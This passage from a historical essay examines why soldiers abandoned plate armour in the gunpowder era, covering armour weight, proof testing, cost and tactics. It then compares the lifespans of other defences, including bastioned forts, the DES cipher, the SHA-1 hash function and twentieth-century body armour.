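Soldiers broadly discarded the thin plates that could not stop a bullet and kept the thick ones that could, as we would expect if the weight ceiling explains the decline. Horsemen gave up their lower-leg plates before 1600 and their arm and thigh plates around 1650, when the cuirassier's harness went out of use. After army reforms in 1765 and 1771, Austrian cuirassiers also stopped wearing the backplate except against the Ottomans, who favoured close combat on horseback, but they kept the breastplate until 1860.

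The cuirassier's armour is better evidence than the sequence alone. It had no plate below the knee, yet examples weigh as much as a complete older suit or considerably more, so the metal elsewhere was evidently thicker.

But the ceiling does not explain why riders gave up shin plates before arm plates, which were also thin. Ffoulkes (1909) observes in *Armour & Weapons* that the leg was the first part of the body to receive plate and the first to lose it. According to Williams, a thirteenth-century horseman's knees and shins were the parts most exposed to sword and axe cuts from men on foot. By 1600 the men on foot mostly had pikes and guns, so the shins were in much less danger. Thick leather boots were an adequate, cheap substitute for the lower-leg plates, while longer thigh plates still protected the rider down to the knee. The reduced danger and the cheap substitute may better explain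 why the shin plates went first.

Infantry armour fits the theory worst. The English pikeman's half-armour weighed less than a fifth of the ceiling, yet later pikemen still gave it up. As early as 1586, officers at the siege of Zutphen were discarding everything except the cuirass. Ffoulkes attributes such choices to forced marches and longer expeditions, on which armour chafed and hindered the troops. Soldiers can fight for an afternoon in armour they would refuse to carry for a month, so the weight they would tolerate on campaign was probably well below 35 kg.

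The weight ceiling also doesn't easily explain the loss of helmets. The head is small and vital, so a good helmet should have been among the last pieces soldiers gave up, but helmets had become rare by about 1700, while some horsemen still wore a cuirass. The weight ceiling accounts well for the loss of limb armour among heavy cavalry, but for much less of what happened to everyone else.

### Plates that came off

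Rich customers could avoid some of these choices by changing their armour to suit the day's fighting. Charles V's Mühlberg garniture of 1544 had around 150 pieces, of which 125 survive. He could combine them into armour for use on foot or on horseback, weighing from 15 kg up to 35 kg, which was as much as a man could usefully wear.

The removable reinforcing breastplates of the 1550s and later were single sheets of steel 3 to 5 mm thick. A horseman could leave his with the baggage until he expected musketeers. A later Greenwich garniture, of the type the Chicago team copied, equipped its owner for every battlefield role with only 17 pieces. It had two removable parts of proof, the reinforcing breastplate and a heavy face guard.

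This arrangement protected a man only if he correctly guessed when he would need the extra layer. A man surprised on the march without it was no safer than one who owned only a light suit. The arrangement also did nothing for the arms and legs, where an extra layer would have brought back the weight problem.

The two nineteenth-century Austrian breastplates still use a simpler form of reinforcing plate, an extra layer of steel welded inside the centre of the chest. The trooper could not take it off, and it adds weight only where a hit was most likely to kill him.

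### What a bullet dent certifies

Buyers could not see slag or judge hardness by eye, so they relied on marks and tests. Before guns became the main concern, the test weapon was often a crossbow. The 1448 statutes of the Angers armourers required two stamps on armour that resisted the most powerful crossbows and one on armour that resisted weaker ones.

Williams found some hardening in 63 per cent of 72 stamped pieces of North Italian armour, but in only 27 per cent of unstamped pieces (12 of 44). Among the pieces with double stamps, the share was 60 per cent (21 of 35). Some historians have taken multiple stamps as a sign of greater protection in general, but pieces with a second stamp were no more likely to be hardened than stamped pieces overall.

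A bullet dent shows only that one spot on the armour withstood a particular ball, fired with a particular charge from a particular distance. Lazar and Kraner report that a 2006 investigation found most of the supposed proof marks it examined came from impacts with about a tenth of the energy of a typical musket ball at realistic combat range. By the 1.6 rule, a plate about a quarter as thick as a musket-proof one could pass such a test.

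Some of those plates could doubtless have stopped more powerful shots, because a dent shows only the minimum that a plate could withstand. The thickest breastplate in the Slovenian group is 7 to 8 mm thick over most of its front and has no proof mark.

A test mark is easiest to tell from battle damage when the dent lies beneath decoration. On an engraved armour of Louis XIV, the artist made the bullet mark the centre of a flower, so the shot came before the engraving. A single dent in a prominent place also suggests a test. Both Austrian breastplates have such a dent on the left of the chest, as does a harquebusier's breastplate described in the Fitzwilliam Museum's *breastplate (body armour)*.

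Bullet holes suggest that a plate was shot after it was sold, since no armourer would want to sell one that had failed a test. One half-armour, formerly at New College, Oxford, has a dent in its reinforcing plate, another in the breastplate underneath, and bullet holes in the helmet and backplate. The damage is probably from battle, although someone could have used the armour for target practice later. A single shallow dent on plain armour is ambiguous, because a workshop test with a reduced charge and a nearly spent ball on the battlefield would leave much the same mark.

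Armourers had an obvious motive to test armour with too little powder, since a full charge could destroy weeks of work. Colombo, an armourer of Brescia, spoiled a breastplate by testing it with excessive charges. In 1667 an Englishman named Verney bought a suit of armour in London after Richard Hals had tested it with enough powder to cover the bullet in the palm of his hand. When Verney asked for a second test, the armourer refused, saying that workmen did not test armour after filing and finishing it.

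Buyers seem to have become wary. A French order of 1568 specified pistol proof separately for the cuirass, helmet, arms and thigh plates, which would prevent a seller from calling the whole suit "of proof" because its breastplate had passed. None of this proves fraud, since the weak dents are consistent both with cheating and with a customary test that everyone in the trade knew to be mild.

Even a test carried out honestly could mislead. Ffoulkes describes one from 1590 in which Sir Henry Lee, who ran the royal armouries, compared English iron from Shropshire with imported metal from Innsbruck. He had equal pistol charges fired at two breastplates of equal weight. The imported metal took only a small dent, and the ball went clean through the Shropshire plate. But the royal workshop at Greenwich had made the breastplate of imported metal, while the Shropshire one had come ready-made from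 the country, so the test compared the armourers' work as well as the metals.

### Which armour survived

Fine armour is overrepresented in museums compared with what ordinary soldiers wore, because families and princes kept costly suits as heirlooms, while plain iron had little value except for reuse. Large stocks of munition armour survive mainly where an arsenal stayed intact, as at Graz.

Williams's Italian sample illustrates how much this could matter. Of its 116 pieces, 72 have a maker's mark and 57 (49 per cent) were hardened. If nine out of ten pieces in actual use had no mark, and marked and unmarked pieces were hardened at the same rates as in the sample, only about 31 per cent would have been hardened. The nine-in-ten figure is invented for the example, but any sample with too many good pieces will overstate the quality of the metal that soldiers wore.

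The bias in thickness is harder to judge. An elegant suit of 2 mm steel was likely to survive because it was beautiful, while an 8 mm breastplate may have survived because it was too heavy to wear. Williams's maximum of about 6 mm by the late sixteenth century is therefore good evidence of what armourers could sell, but weaker evidence of what men wore in battle.

Whole suits need particular caution, because dealers and collectors often assembled them from unrelated parts, and the total weight may be one that no soldier ever carried. In *A Study of the German 'Gothic' 15th-Century Equestrian Armour*, Edge and Williams (2001) found that the best-known armour in London's Wallace Collection, a fifteenth-century German set for man and horse, was assembled in the nineteenth century from at least five armours. The heavy breastplate of about 1600 in Slovenia also belongs to a composite suit, and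 its etched battle scenes are probably a later addition.

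## Written records of cost, tactics and command

Not all the soldiers and officials who wrote about armour while it was disappearing thought it had stopped working. They complained as often about its weight and price, or about officers who let their men go without it. Most were also campaigning for something, so it helps to know what each wanted.

### The English quarrel of the 1590s

Much of the English evidence comes from a dispute over whether guns should replace the longbow. Sir John Smythe wanted to keep the longbow. Sir Roger Williams (a soldier, not the metallurgist Alan Williams) and Humfrey Barwick, who had both fought in France and the Low Countries, preferred guns. Both sides discussed armour because they had to say what their weapons could do to a man wearing it.

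Sir John Smythe, in *Certain Discourses* (1590), complained that English officers back from the Low Countries scorned their ancestors for wearing "too much armour, or pieces of iron". These officers thought a pikeman well protected by a helmet, a collar, a breastplate and a backplate, with nothing on his shoulders, arms, hands or thighs. They wanted much the same for a horseman, with some proof against shot, and thought all limb armour unnecessary.

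Smythe thought this foolish, because a wound in the arm or thigh would end a man's fighting for the day. His main example was the poet and soldier Sir Philip Sidney, who died in 1586 after a musket ball broke his thigh bone. Sidney had left off his thigh plates, and gentlemen who saw him hit believed the plates would have saved the bone, because the ball had nearly spent its force. This is plausible, since the balls slowed quickly in the Graz tests, but the witnesses could only guess how much force was left. Sidney may not have left the plates off to follow fashion, since in another account he lent them to Sir William Pelham.

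Smythe also accused captains of withholding their soldiers' pay and letting many of them serve "without any kind of armour at all". If he was right, some English soldiers went without armour because of neglect or fraud, not because of the musket. But he admitted that his stories of misconduct came from other people, and he wanted to discredit the officers who were trying to abolish the bow.

Roger Williams said that he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 archers. In his chapter on the subject, transcribed in Bow vs. Musket's *Sir Roger William's Briefe Discourse of VVarre* (2015), he wrote that horsemen wore such good armour that archers could not hurt them, and that men who knew this fought more bravely. Archers could still kill the horses, which put the riders out of action for the day but usually left them alive. Smythe and Roger Williams agreed on little else, but both thought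 that armour made men bolder. Roger Williams had a motive for praising it, since armour that stopped arrows helped his case against the bow.

Barwick argued for the gun at greater length in *A breefe discourse, concerning the force and effect of all manuall weapons* (1592). According to Bow vs. Musket's *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick* (2015), he grew up shooting the longbow but rated the musket above it for range, accuracy and killing power. He reportedly claimed that a musket could kill a man in armour of proof at 200 yards, although one modern historian gives the distance as 100 yards.

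The longer distance is hard to believe if the armour was good. At the rate of slowing measured at Graz, a ball would keep about an eighth of its energy at 200 yards, or perhaps a quarter, since air resistance weakens as the ball slows. Even the most powerful Graz musket would then have delivered less than 2,000 J, enough to pierce about 3 mm of mild steel. Barwick may have meant armour that was proof only against pistols.

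An earlier French manual is more balanced. Ffoulkes (1912), in *The Armourer and His Craft*, dates the passage to 1537 and attributes it to Langey, the title of the commander Guillaume du Bellay. The writer conceded that armour was too weak to resist artillery or handguns, but said it protected a man from pikes, swords, stones, arrows and crossbows, and might save him even from an arquebus if the gun was badly loaded, overheated or too far away.

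Bow vs. Musket's *Raimond Fourquevaux* (2015) reproduces another passage, probably from the same book, which appeared under more than one author's name. The writer complains that every man now wants to be an arquebusier, and cannot tell whether they want higher wages, a lighter load or a place further from the fighting. As men moved into jobs that required less armour, it could therefore lose users even if no bullet pierced it.

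### What armour cost

Accounts of the city of Norwich from 1587 and 1588 record that it sold black corselets, the body armour of a pikeman, at 47 shillings each, and pikes at 3 shillings and 8 pence. Armour therefore made up 93 per cent of the price of a pike and corselet. Even with a sword and dagger "of the worst sort" at 7 shillings, armour's share was more than four-fifths.

Armour was also expensive to maintain. A 1564 report on stores at the Tower of London describes 500 corselets that had been under the sea five years earlier. Because of the salt, they would not stay clean unless they were blackened. Blackening cost £125 for the batch, or 5 shillings per corselet, about a tenth of what Norwich later charged for one. Viscount Dillon quotes the report in his edition of *A Letter of Sir Henry Lee, 1590, on the trial of Iron* (1888).

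Lee's letter to Lord Burghley of 12 October 1590 is the source for the trial in which imported metal beat Shropshire iron. The trial arose from a dispute over supply, in which a Shropshire gentleman wanted the armourers to use metal from his county. The queen's council chose two men to watch the trial, one of them Lee's cousin. *The Armourer and His Craft* points out that the master craftsman at Greenwich, who came from Innsbruck, had an interest in the success of foreign metal.

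Local gentlemen resented the expense of equipping soldiers. In a dialogue that the soldier Robert Barret published in 1598, one of them says that when the queen orders his neighbours to train men and provide armour, they ask why they should bear the "great charge" of guns, pikes and corselets when their ancestors won battles with bows and bills. Bow vs. Musket's *Robert Barret* (2015) transcribes the exchange. The neighbours objected to paying for guns as well, so their complaint is poor evidence that armour in particular had become unaffordable.

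Men were also reluctant to wear the armour they had. By 1590 English soldiers received an extra penny a day for wearing and carrying their armour, because they had habitually handed it to the baggage carriers, who bruised and broke it. In 1593 Sir Richard Hawkins complained that his sailors would not use theirs and thought a pot of wine a better defence. There was clearly a market for lighter armour. In 1628 or 1629 a man named Whetstone proposed to make light armour "as good as proof", but no details of his method survive.

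The difference in cost was larger for cavalry. In England in 1629, a cuirassier's equipment, excluding the horse, cost nearly four times as much as that of a harquebusier, a lighter horseman who carried a short gun. According to a cavalry manual from 1632, harquebusiers had by then replaced all their armour with coats of thick buff leather.

The cuirassier also needed a particular type of strong, very expensive horse. Such horses became increasingly scarce during the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, and the armour was of little use without them. Some commanders persisted with the armour. Count Pappenheim championed armoured cavalry in Germany, and Sir Arthur Haselrig led a unit of cuirassiers for Parliament in the English Civil War. People called Haselrig's men the London Lobsters, which suggests that a man covered in plate had become an odd sight.

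### Armoured men take up the pistol

Armoured horsemen wanted guns long before anyone could make one that suited them. In the second quarter of the fifteenth century, the Sienese engineer Mariano Taccola drew a man in full plate firing a handgun from the saddle, which left him no free hand for the reins. The wheellock solved that problem, and by about 1550 some horsemen carried a short carbine and at least two pistols.

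Armour and pistols worked well together. A pistol did little harm except at close range, and armour improved the rider's chance of getting that close. Once there, he might have three to five shots, while a musketeer on foot had only one. Wheellocks often misfired, especially if they had been loaded for some time, so carrying extra pistols also gave the rider a backup. Gunsmiths tried to fit more shots into each weapon. One German pistol dated 1554 has two barrels and two locks, and a six-shot wheellock revolver survives from about 1600.

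In an extract in Will's Commonplace Book (2012), Roger Williams, who had served alongside pistoleers, accepts that a well-loaded pistol fired at close quarters killed more men than the lance. But he reckoned that at most ten or twenty pistoleers in a hundred used it properly. The rest fired from 100 or 160 yards and wheeled away, which let lancers charge them in the side as they turned. He had often seen pistoleers run from lancers a third their number.

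A pistol ball fired from 100 yards would have done little to a man in good armour, since the Graz pistol lost a third of its energy in the first 30 metres. If most pistoleers fired from that far away, as Roger Williams says, their caution protected armoured men almost as much as the steel did. Williams wanted lancers to carry at least one pistol too. Horsemen went on training with both weapons, and the lance remained in use some way into the seventeenth century.

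### What massed volleys changed

A single musketeer posed little danger to a charging horseman. According to Roger Williams, the trumpets usually sounded the charge at about 240 yards. At 8 yards a second, a plausible speed for a loaded horse, the rider would cover that distance in 30 seconds. The musketeer needed about a minute to reload, so he could fire only once and would probably miss.

Large groups of musketeers who all fired together had a similar problem. Cavalry could tempt them into firing at long range and then charge while they reloaded. Drill solved this by training the ranks to fire in turn. Suppose that 600 musketeers stand in ten ranks of 60. The ranks fire six seconds apart, and each walks to the back to reload after firing. By the time the tenth rank has fired, the first is ready again. In a 30-second charge the cavalry face five volleys, or 300 balls, with the last fired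 at very close range.

This drill never gave the cavalry a safe minute in which to charge, but it did not make anyone load faster, and a single volley from all 600 men would have sent twice as many balls. To fire more balls, an army needed faster loading or more guns. By the English Civil War, half to two-thirds of the infantry carried guns, according to Foard (2009), in *Guidance on Recording Lead Bullets from Early Modern Battlefields*.

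More musket balls meant more hits on the horse and on the rider's thinner plates. Suppose that a fifth of all hits land on a proof breastplate or helmet, which stops them, and that any other hit puts the rider out of the charge. The proportion is invented, but a low one is plausible because the horse is a large part of the target. If hits fall at random and average one per rider, about 37 riders in 100 get through without armour and about 45 with it. If hits average three per rider, the charge fails either way, because only about 5 in 100 get through without armour and 9 with it.

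Speed protects both man and horse. On the same assumptions, a rider who crosses the ground in a fifth less time faces a fifth fewer balls, which protects him as much as the proof armour does. If the armour's weight makes the charge take a quarter longer, the extra fire he faces cancels the armour's benefit. Plate was still useful against swords and pikes, but only to riders who reached the enemy.

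Heavy fire also made charging steady infantry a poor use of cavalry, although pikes had already made it risky. In 1590 Roger Williams wrote, in a chapter included in Bow vs. Musket, that few well-led horsemen would charge infantry in formation unless they saw a gap or the infantry began to waver. Lighter horsemen were cheaper and better suited to scouting, raiding and pursuit, which depended more on the horse's speed and endurance.

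### Rival explanations of the decline

Some people at the time believed that bullets had beaten plate. In an English pamphlet of 1588, a swaggering musketeer promises that his enemy's corselet will not save him, "though it be made of proofe". In its strongest form, this explanation is that the musket forced armourers to make plate so heavy that men gave it up even when it could stop a bullet. Ffoulkes noticed that later records mention pistol proof more often, and inferred that soldiers preferred the risk of a musket ball to the weight of armour that could stop one.

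This accounts for the thicker breastplates and the loss of the thin plates on the limbs. It is less convincing about the lighter armour of pikemen, and it does not easily explain why some soldiers went on recommending armour. In the eighteenth century the French commander Marshal Saxe still wanted cavalry to wear it, because he believed that swords, lances and spent bullets caused a large proportion of wounds.

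Cost matters most when an army is large. At Norwich prices, a town could equip five men with a pike, sword and dagger for the price of equipping one man with the same weapons and a corselet. Cost also explains why commanders replaced cuirassiers with horsemen who cost little more than a quarter as much to equip. Cost and the shortage of horses explain why the change came around 1650 better than any change in the gun does, since the Graz team found no significant ballistic improvement over the period. But good armour had always been expensive, and its price cannot explain why soldiers who already had armour left it with the baggage, or why officers who could afford full armour went without it.

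The soldiers who wrote about tactics said little about money. The website Bow vs. Musket stresses that Roger Williams gave no economic reasons for abandoning the bow. If such writers also failed to mention the price of armour, that would prove little, because captains wrote mainly about fighting, while towns and treasuries paid for the equipment.

The demand for mobility explains much that cost does not, including why soldiers handed over their armour on the march and why officers wore only a cuirass in 1590. It also explains why lighter horsemen prospered. Volley fire was probably not the main reason commanders gave up heavy cavalry. Until almost 1700, infantry found it difficult to keep up enough fire for long enough to stop an armoured charge, yet the cuirassier's harness had gone soon after 1650.

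Neither mobility nor the weight ceiling explains the loss of the helmet well. Sir James Turner observed in 1670 that officers had mostly stopped wearing helmets, though some still wore the plumes. Those men were at least partly following fashion.

A fourth explanation is that the nobility's role changed. A medieval knight held local power and had his own fighting men. From the sixteenth century, especially in France, nobles increasingly took up careers at court and in politics, and it became less acceptable for them to command private forces. Armourers therefore lost their best customers for costly suits designed around one man's skill in combat.

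Smythe's book describes an example of this change in England. In 1588, as the army gathered at Tilbury against the Spanish invasion, a regiment of 4,000 men served in large companies under knights and esquires. Officers with experience of the Low Countries pressed the Earl of Leicester to divide it into companies of 150 or 200 and put professional captains in charge. Smythe sided with the knights and suspected the professionals of wanting the posts for profit.

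The change in the nobility's role fits the disappearance of the finest suits, but it explains little about the munition armour of common soldiers. Noblemen also did not consider firearms beneath them. They collected pistols and posed for portraits in armour, holding pistols, although the hero of Ariosto's poem *Orlando Furioso* (1516) throws a captured gun into the sea because he thinks it a coward's weapon.

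Guns probably contributed to the decline of plate armour mainly by making good protection heavy. Cost and the shortage of horses then strongly influenced when the heavy cavalry gave up armour, while the burden of marching best explains why the infantry did. The change in the nobility mainly affected the most expensive armour. The written evidence is too thin and partisan to show how much each cause contributed.

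### Did the musket become lighter?

Once few enemies wore armour, soldiers no longer needed a gun heavy enough to pierce it and may have switched to a handier one, but the evidence for this is weak.

Bullets from battlefields suggest that musket balls did become smaller. Foard plots the weights of round lead balls from the battle of Edgehill (1642) on a scale that ends just below 40 g. The typical sixteenth-century musket in Balagan's compilation fired a two-ounce ball (about 57 g). Unless Foard's scale leaves out larger balls, the muskets at Edgehill fired much lighter balls than that. A smaller ball allows a lighter barrel, but it does not prove that gunsmiths made barrels lighter.

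Cuirassiers still wore near-full armour in 1642, and English pikemen still wore corselets, so if the musket ball had already shrunk by then, the disappearance of armour cannot have caused the change. The smaller ball did not make armour much easier to wear, either. At the same speed, a 38 g ball has two-thirds of the energy of a 57 g one. By the thickness rule, the plate needed to stop it would be 22 per cent thinner if only energy is considered, but only 8 per cent thinner if the size of the ball is also taken into account.

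Soldiers had good reasons to want a lighter gun whether or not the enemy wore armour. In 1590 Smythe complained about the caliver, a gun smaller than the musket, because men in retreat found it too heavy and threw it away. Foard notes that the calibres of the arquebus and caliver had gone out of use by the Civil War. If musketeers had taken over the work of men with lighter guns, they would have wanted a musket they could carry all day. Infantry probably wanted lighter guns for much the same reason they wanted less armour.

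## How long other defences lasted

The decline of plate armour is only one case, which is too few to establish a typical rate. Four other defences are worth comparing with it: high stone walls, a cipher, a function used to check digital documents, and the body armour soldiers wore after 1700. The useful dates for each are when the new threat appeared, when the defence first clearly failed, when a replacement existed, and when people stopped relying on the old defence.

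### Castle walls and siege guns

Medieval builders worried mainly about attackers climbing over their walls, so they built them high. Because stone and labour were limited, high walls had to be thin. *Collections* explains that this made sense while the heaviest siege weapons were catapults, which usually knocked off battlements but seldom breached the wall.

For almost a century, guns made little difference to sieges. At Berwick in 1333, English gunners wrecked houses in the town, but the Scots held out until they ran short of food. A small cannon cost 13s 4d in 1353, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older siege engine (Rogers 1993, *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*). Armies could therefore afford guns long before guns could bring down a strong wall.

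Several improvements in artillery came together between about 1400 and 1430. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from little more than the width of the ball to at least three times its width, so the gas pushed the ball for longer. They also learned to build big barrels from iron staves and hoops. Gunpowder formed into grains burned faster. In about 1423, garrisons in northern France began surrendering because their walls were broken rather than because they were starving. The strongest places held out for another generation. Harfleur resisted an English siege for more than three months in 1440, but came to terms in 1449 after a 17-day bombardment.

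The shock came much later in Italy. Charles VIII of France reached the fortress of Mordano on 19 October 1494 and sacked it the next day, though the fortress might have been expected to delay him for weeks. Counting from Mordano instead of the 1420s makes the Italian response look about seventy years faster.

### How the bastion restored the defence

Engineers responded to the cannon by building low, thick banks of packed earth faced with brick or stone. A solid cannonball shatters masonry but only pushes earth a short distance. A wide ditch in front protected the base of the wall and made up for some of the height lost by building low.

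A low wall is easier to climb, so the defenders now had to shoot anyone who reached it. Round and square towers made this difficult, because men on one tower could not see a patch of ground at the foot of the next. A bastion is a projecting platform with two long faces that meet in a point and two short flanks that join it to the main wall. Gunners on one bastion's flank could fire along the wall and across the face of the next bastion, leaving attackers nowhere to hide. The slanting faces also made many cannonballs glance off. Neighbouring bastions had to be within musket range of each other, but spacing them more closely wasted money.

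*Fortification Renaissance* (Vigus, 2013) traces the pointed shape to Greek and Roman writers and finds it in the towers of the castle of Lucera in southern Italy, which it dates to 1233. In the 1440s the architect Leon Battista Alberti recommended angled projections without mentioning guns. This is good evidence that engineers did not have to invent the shape. But a pointed tower on a high, thin wall would still have fallen to cannon, and engineers took decades to combine the shape with low, earth-backed walls.

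The first regular four-sided fort with a pointed bastion at every corner was at Nettuno, south of Rome. *The Papal State and the Birth of the Modern Fortress* (Brunelli, 2025) places it in the reign of Pope Alexander VI, who died in 1503, though the exact date is uncertain. Other builders did not immediately copy it. The papal fortress at Civitavecchia, begun in December 1508, had round corner towers. In 1526 a team of leading architects inspected the pope's northern fortresses and could recommend only partial repairs to old castles, such as clearing the moats and sloping the walls. At Forlì they found barrels of stones and earth on the defences, which could have endangered the garrison if a cannonball hit them.

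Rogers dates the mature bastioned fortress to the 1520s to 1540s, about a century after guns began to beat strong walls in France. The delay was 30 to 50 years if counted from Mordano. The design took longer to spread. Martens, in *Planning Bastions*, treats an inspection tour of 1553 as the point when engineers in the Low Countries moved from adding bastions to planning complete bastioned systems.

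The new forts made a town slow to capture, though not impossible. The siege of Breda in 1624 lasted nine months, and the siege of Ostend, which began in 1601, lasted three years. The forts also needed large garrisons and cost far more than a nobleman could spend on protecting his house, so only kings and cities could rely on walls again.

Forts of this type lasted until the nineteenth century, when shells that burst over the open gun platforms led engineers to put the guns inside brick chambers. Fort Pulaski in Georgia, finished in 1847, was one of these newer forts. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Siege and Reduction of Fort Pulaski*, the US Army's chief engineer had said, "You might as well bombard the Rocky Mountains". The National Park Service's *Rifled Cannon* records that Robert E. Lee had also assured the fort's commander that rifled cannon "cannot breach your walls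 at that distance". In April 1862, Union gunners used rifled cannon to force the fort's surrender after 30 hours.

Earth again withstood gunfire better than masonry. Union guns smashed the brick walls of Fort Sumter, but the Confederate garrison mounted cannon in the rubble, and further bombardment could not flatten it.

### A cipher with a fixed key

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, was a cipher that the US government adopted for sensitive but unclassified information. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency NIST, dates its issue to 23 November 1977. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. A DES key is 56 binary digits, or bits, long, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who knows part of a message can try each key in turn until one produces the right text.

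Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try, so halving the price of computing offsets one bit. A cipher with a fixed key length therefore gets cheaper to break every year, even if nobody finds a flaw in it.

The agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), discussed this danger before it adopted the cipher. At a workshop in 1976, one participant guessed that a machine that could find one key a day would cost $200 million, and that nobody would ever build it. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years, NBS reported. At that rate the cost would halve every 18 months, so each extra bit of key length would protect the cipher for only that much longer. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a study of such searches in June 1977, which Diffie (1998) cites in his foreword to a book on the machine that eventually carried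 one out.

The government reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993. In January 1997 RSA, a security company, offered a prize for finding a DES key. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found it in 96 days, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF 1999). A second contest in February 1998 took 41 days. That July, the foundation's purpose-built machine won a third contest in 56 hours.

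EFF announced that the machine cost less than $250,000 and tested 88 billion keys a second. The team was lucky to find the key in 56 hours, because the machine could have covered only about a quarter of the possible keys in that time. An average search covers half of them, which would have taken nearly five days. Finding a key every day would have needed about five machines, at a total cost of about $1.2 million. The cost had therefore fallen about 170-fold from the 1976 figure of $200 million, ignoring inflation, or tenfold every ten years. That is half the rate the pessimists had claimed, although the 1976 figure was one man's guess.

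NIST said in 1993 that it would consider alternatives, but it did not approve a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, until 2001 (NIST, 2005). The new standard's shortest key has 128 bits. At 18 months a bit, the extra 72 bits would add 108 years of protection against this kind of search, or about twice that at the slower rate calculated above. Neither figure allows for a mathematical shortcut or a new kind of computer.

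The old cipher, DES, remained an official standard for almost seven years after the 56-hour search. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) still included it, alongside Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times to each block of text. NIST withdrew the standard on 19 May 2005 but still allowed DES as a component of Triple DES. NIST had kept the old cipher in use by adding layers, as an armourer adds a reinforcing plate, but the extra layers made encryption slower.

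### A hash function with a published flaw

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string called a digest, in this case 160 bits long. It has been in official use since 1995, according to NIST. A digital signature usually covers the digest rather than the whole document, so the signature is only as trustworthy as the link between the digest and the document.

An attacker can exploit a collision, a pair of different documents with the same digest, by persuading someone to sign the harmless document and then attaching the signature to the other. Because any matching pair will do, a brute-force search needs only about 2^80 attempts, not 2^160. That is still about a million billion billion, so SHA-1 was safe as long as nobody knew a quicker way.

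In 2005 researchers described a quicker way to attack SHA-1, and it became practical in 2017, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). NIST discouraged the use of SHA-1 from 2011 and barred it from most new signatures in 2013. In August 2015 it again told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, although they could still use it to check old ones (NIST, 2022). In December 2022 NIST set a deadline of 31 December 2030 for removing SHA-1 from all applications that protect information. The deadline falls 25 years after the weakness was published.

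A replacement was available throughout this delay, since NIST had standardised the stronger SHA-2 family in 2002, before anyone published the attack. The delay was probably because many systems had SHA-1 built into them and people still needed to check old signatures. NIST expects that some people will still need SHA-1 after the deadline to handle information protected with it earlier.

Dark Reading's *NIST Finally Retires SHA-1, Kind Of* (2022) describes SHA-1 as easy to crack, which is too sweeping because its protection, like that of a pikeman's breastplate, depended on the attack. The attack produces collisions but does not let anyone work backwards from a digest to an unknown message, so some uses of SHA-1 were in much less danger than signatures.

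### Body armour after 1700

Rifles became standard infantry weapons in the 1850s and made breastplates much less useful. Austrian cuirassiers wore theirs until 1860, but French cuirassiers still rode to war in them in August 1914.

Infantry had mostly fought without armour or shields since the seventeenth century. Senft's *Military use of Ballistic Shields* dates the revival of the shield to the siege of Port Arthur in 1904 and 1905. Japanese soldiers there used steel shields about 10 mm thick, weighing 11 to 17 kg, to protect men cutting barbed wire or digging trenches. Like the heavy siege armour of earlier centuries, these shields suited men who did not have to move far.

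The First World War created the same conditions along whole fronts. France ordered 65,000 Daigre shields, which weighed about 9.5 kg and could hang from a soldier's neck like a breastplate. They stopped ordinary German rifle bullets at close range. Germany also issued steel body armour, mainly to sentries and machine-gunners.

Steel had improved roughly as fast as guns had. Senft quotes the armour specialist Bashford Dean, who wrote in 1920 that a quarter of an inch (6.4 mm) of good alloy steel would stop a service rifle bullet at 50 yards. That is about as thick as the musket-proof breastplates of the late sixteenth century. By Dean's figures, a flat chest plate of that thickness, measuring 12 by 14 inches, would weigh 12 lb (5.4 kg), close to the weight of the heavy Slovenian breastplate of about 1600.

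This recovery did not last. German soldiers found that a bullet pierced steel better if they pulled it out of its cartridge and put it back in backwards. British officers bought rifles made for hunting elephants and other big game. By 1916 both sides also had armour-piercing bullets, and Dean estimated that stopping one took 0.4 inches of the best steel, which would have brought the weight of the same chest plate to nearly 19 lb (8.5 kg). Shields became rarer as makers thickened them. The Germans got more use out of theirs by hiding them among rubbish and putting up decoys.

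The steel helmet did better. Most infantry had gone without one for two centuries, but armies brought it back in 1915 and 1916 because shell fragments were now causing so many wounds. Many of these fragments were slow enough for a thin helmet to stop.

Body armour that could stop bullets returned to general use only with new materials. American helicopter crews in Vietnam wore ceramic plates in the 1960s. DuPont developed Kevlar, a strong synthetic fibre, in the same decade, and it went into bullet-resistant vests in the 1970s. Layers of fibre catch a pistol bullet and spread its force. A hard ceramic plate breaks up or blunts a rifle bullet, and the backing catches the pieces. Modern infantry usually wear such plates only over the chest and back, sometimes with small ones at the sides, because weight still limits how much armour a soldier can wear.

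### The intervals compared

The table gives approximate intervals. No single battle marks the first failure of the cavalry breastplate, so the last two columns in its row start from the arrival of rifles in the 1850s. "Replacement" in that row means modern ceramic armour.

| Defence | New threat to first clear failure | Failure to replacement | Failure to end of general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stone walls | 90 years (1333–1423) | 100 years or more | no clear date |
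| Brick forts | about 2 years (to 1862) | none, since earthworks already existed | about 3 years |
| DES | 20 years (1977–1997) | 4 years | 8 years |
| SHA-1 | 12 years (2005–2017) | none, since SHA-2 already existed | 13 years, on the 2022 plan |
| Cavalry breastplate | no clear date | about 110 years | under 10 years (Austria) to about 60 (France) |

The three-year figure for brick forts is based on the National Park Service's *The Breeched Corner*, which describes them as completely obsolete by the end of the American Civil War in 1865. This is a judgement about the design, and armies still occupied some brick forts after that year.

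An average of these intervals would not be useful. They do not get steadily shorter over time, since brick forts lost their value faster in the 1860s than SHA-1 did in the 2000s. The starting point also matters as much as it did for the musket. DES went out of use faster than SHA-1 when measured from the first clear failure, but more slowly when measured from the first published warning, after which DES took 28 years and SHA-1 will have taken 25.

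Having a replacement ready did not guarantee a quick change. SHA-2 was available throughout the decline of SHA-1, whereas NIST still had to choose a successor to DES when the first public search for a DES key succeeded. The number of separate people who had to change their equipment and the visibility of the failure seem to have mattered more. A forged signature is harder to notice than a hole in a fort's wall because it looks exactly like a valid one.

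### Defences that held

All these cases are famous because the defence failed. Historians write less about new threats that turned out not to matter much, so defences in general look more fragile than they are.

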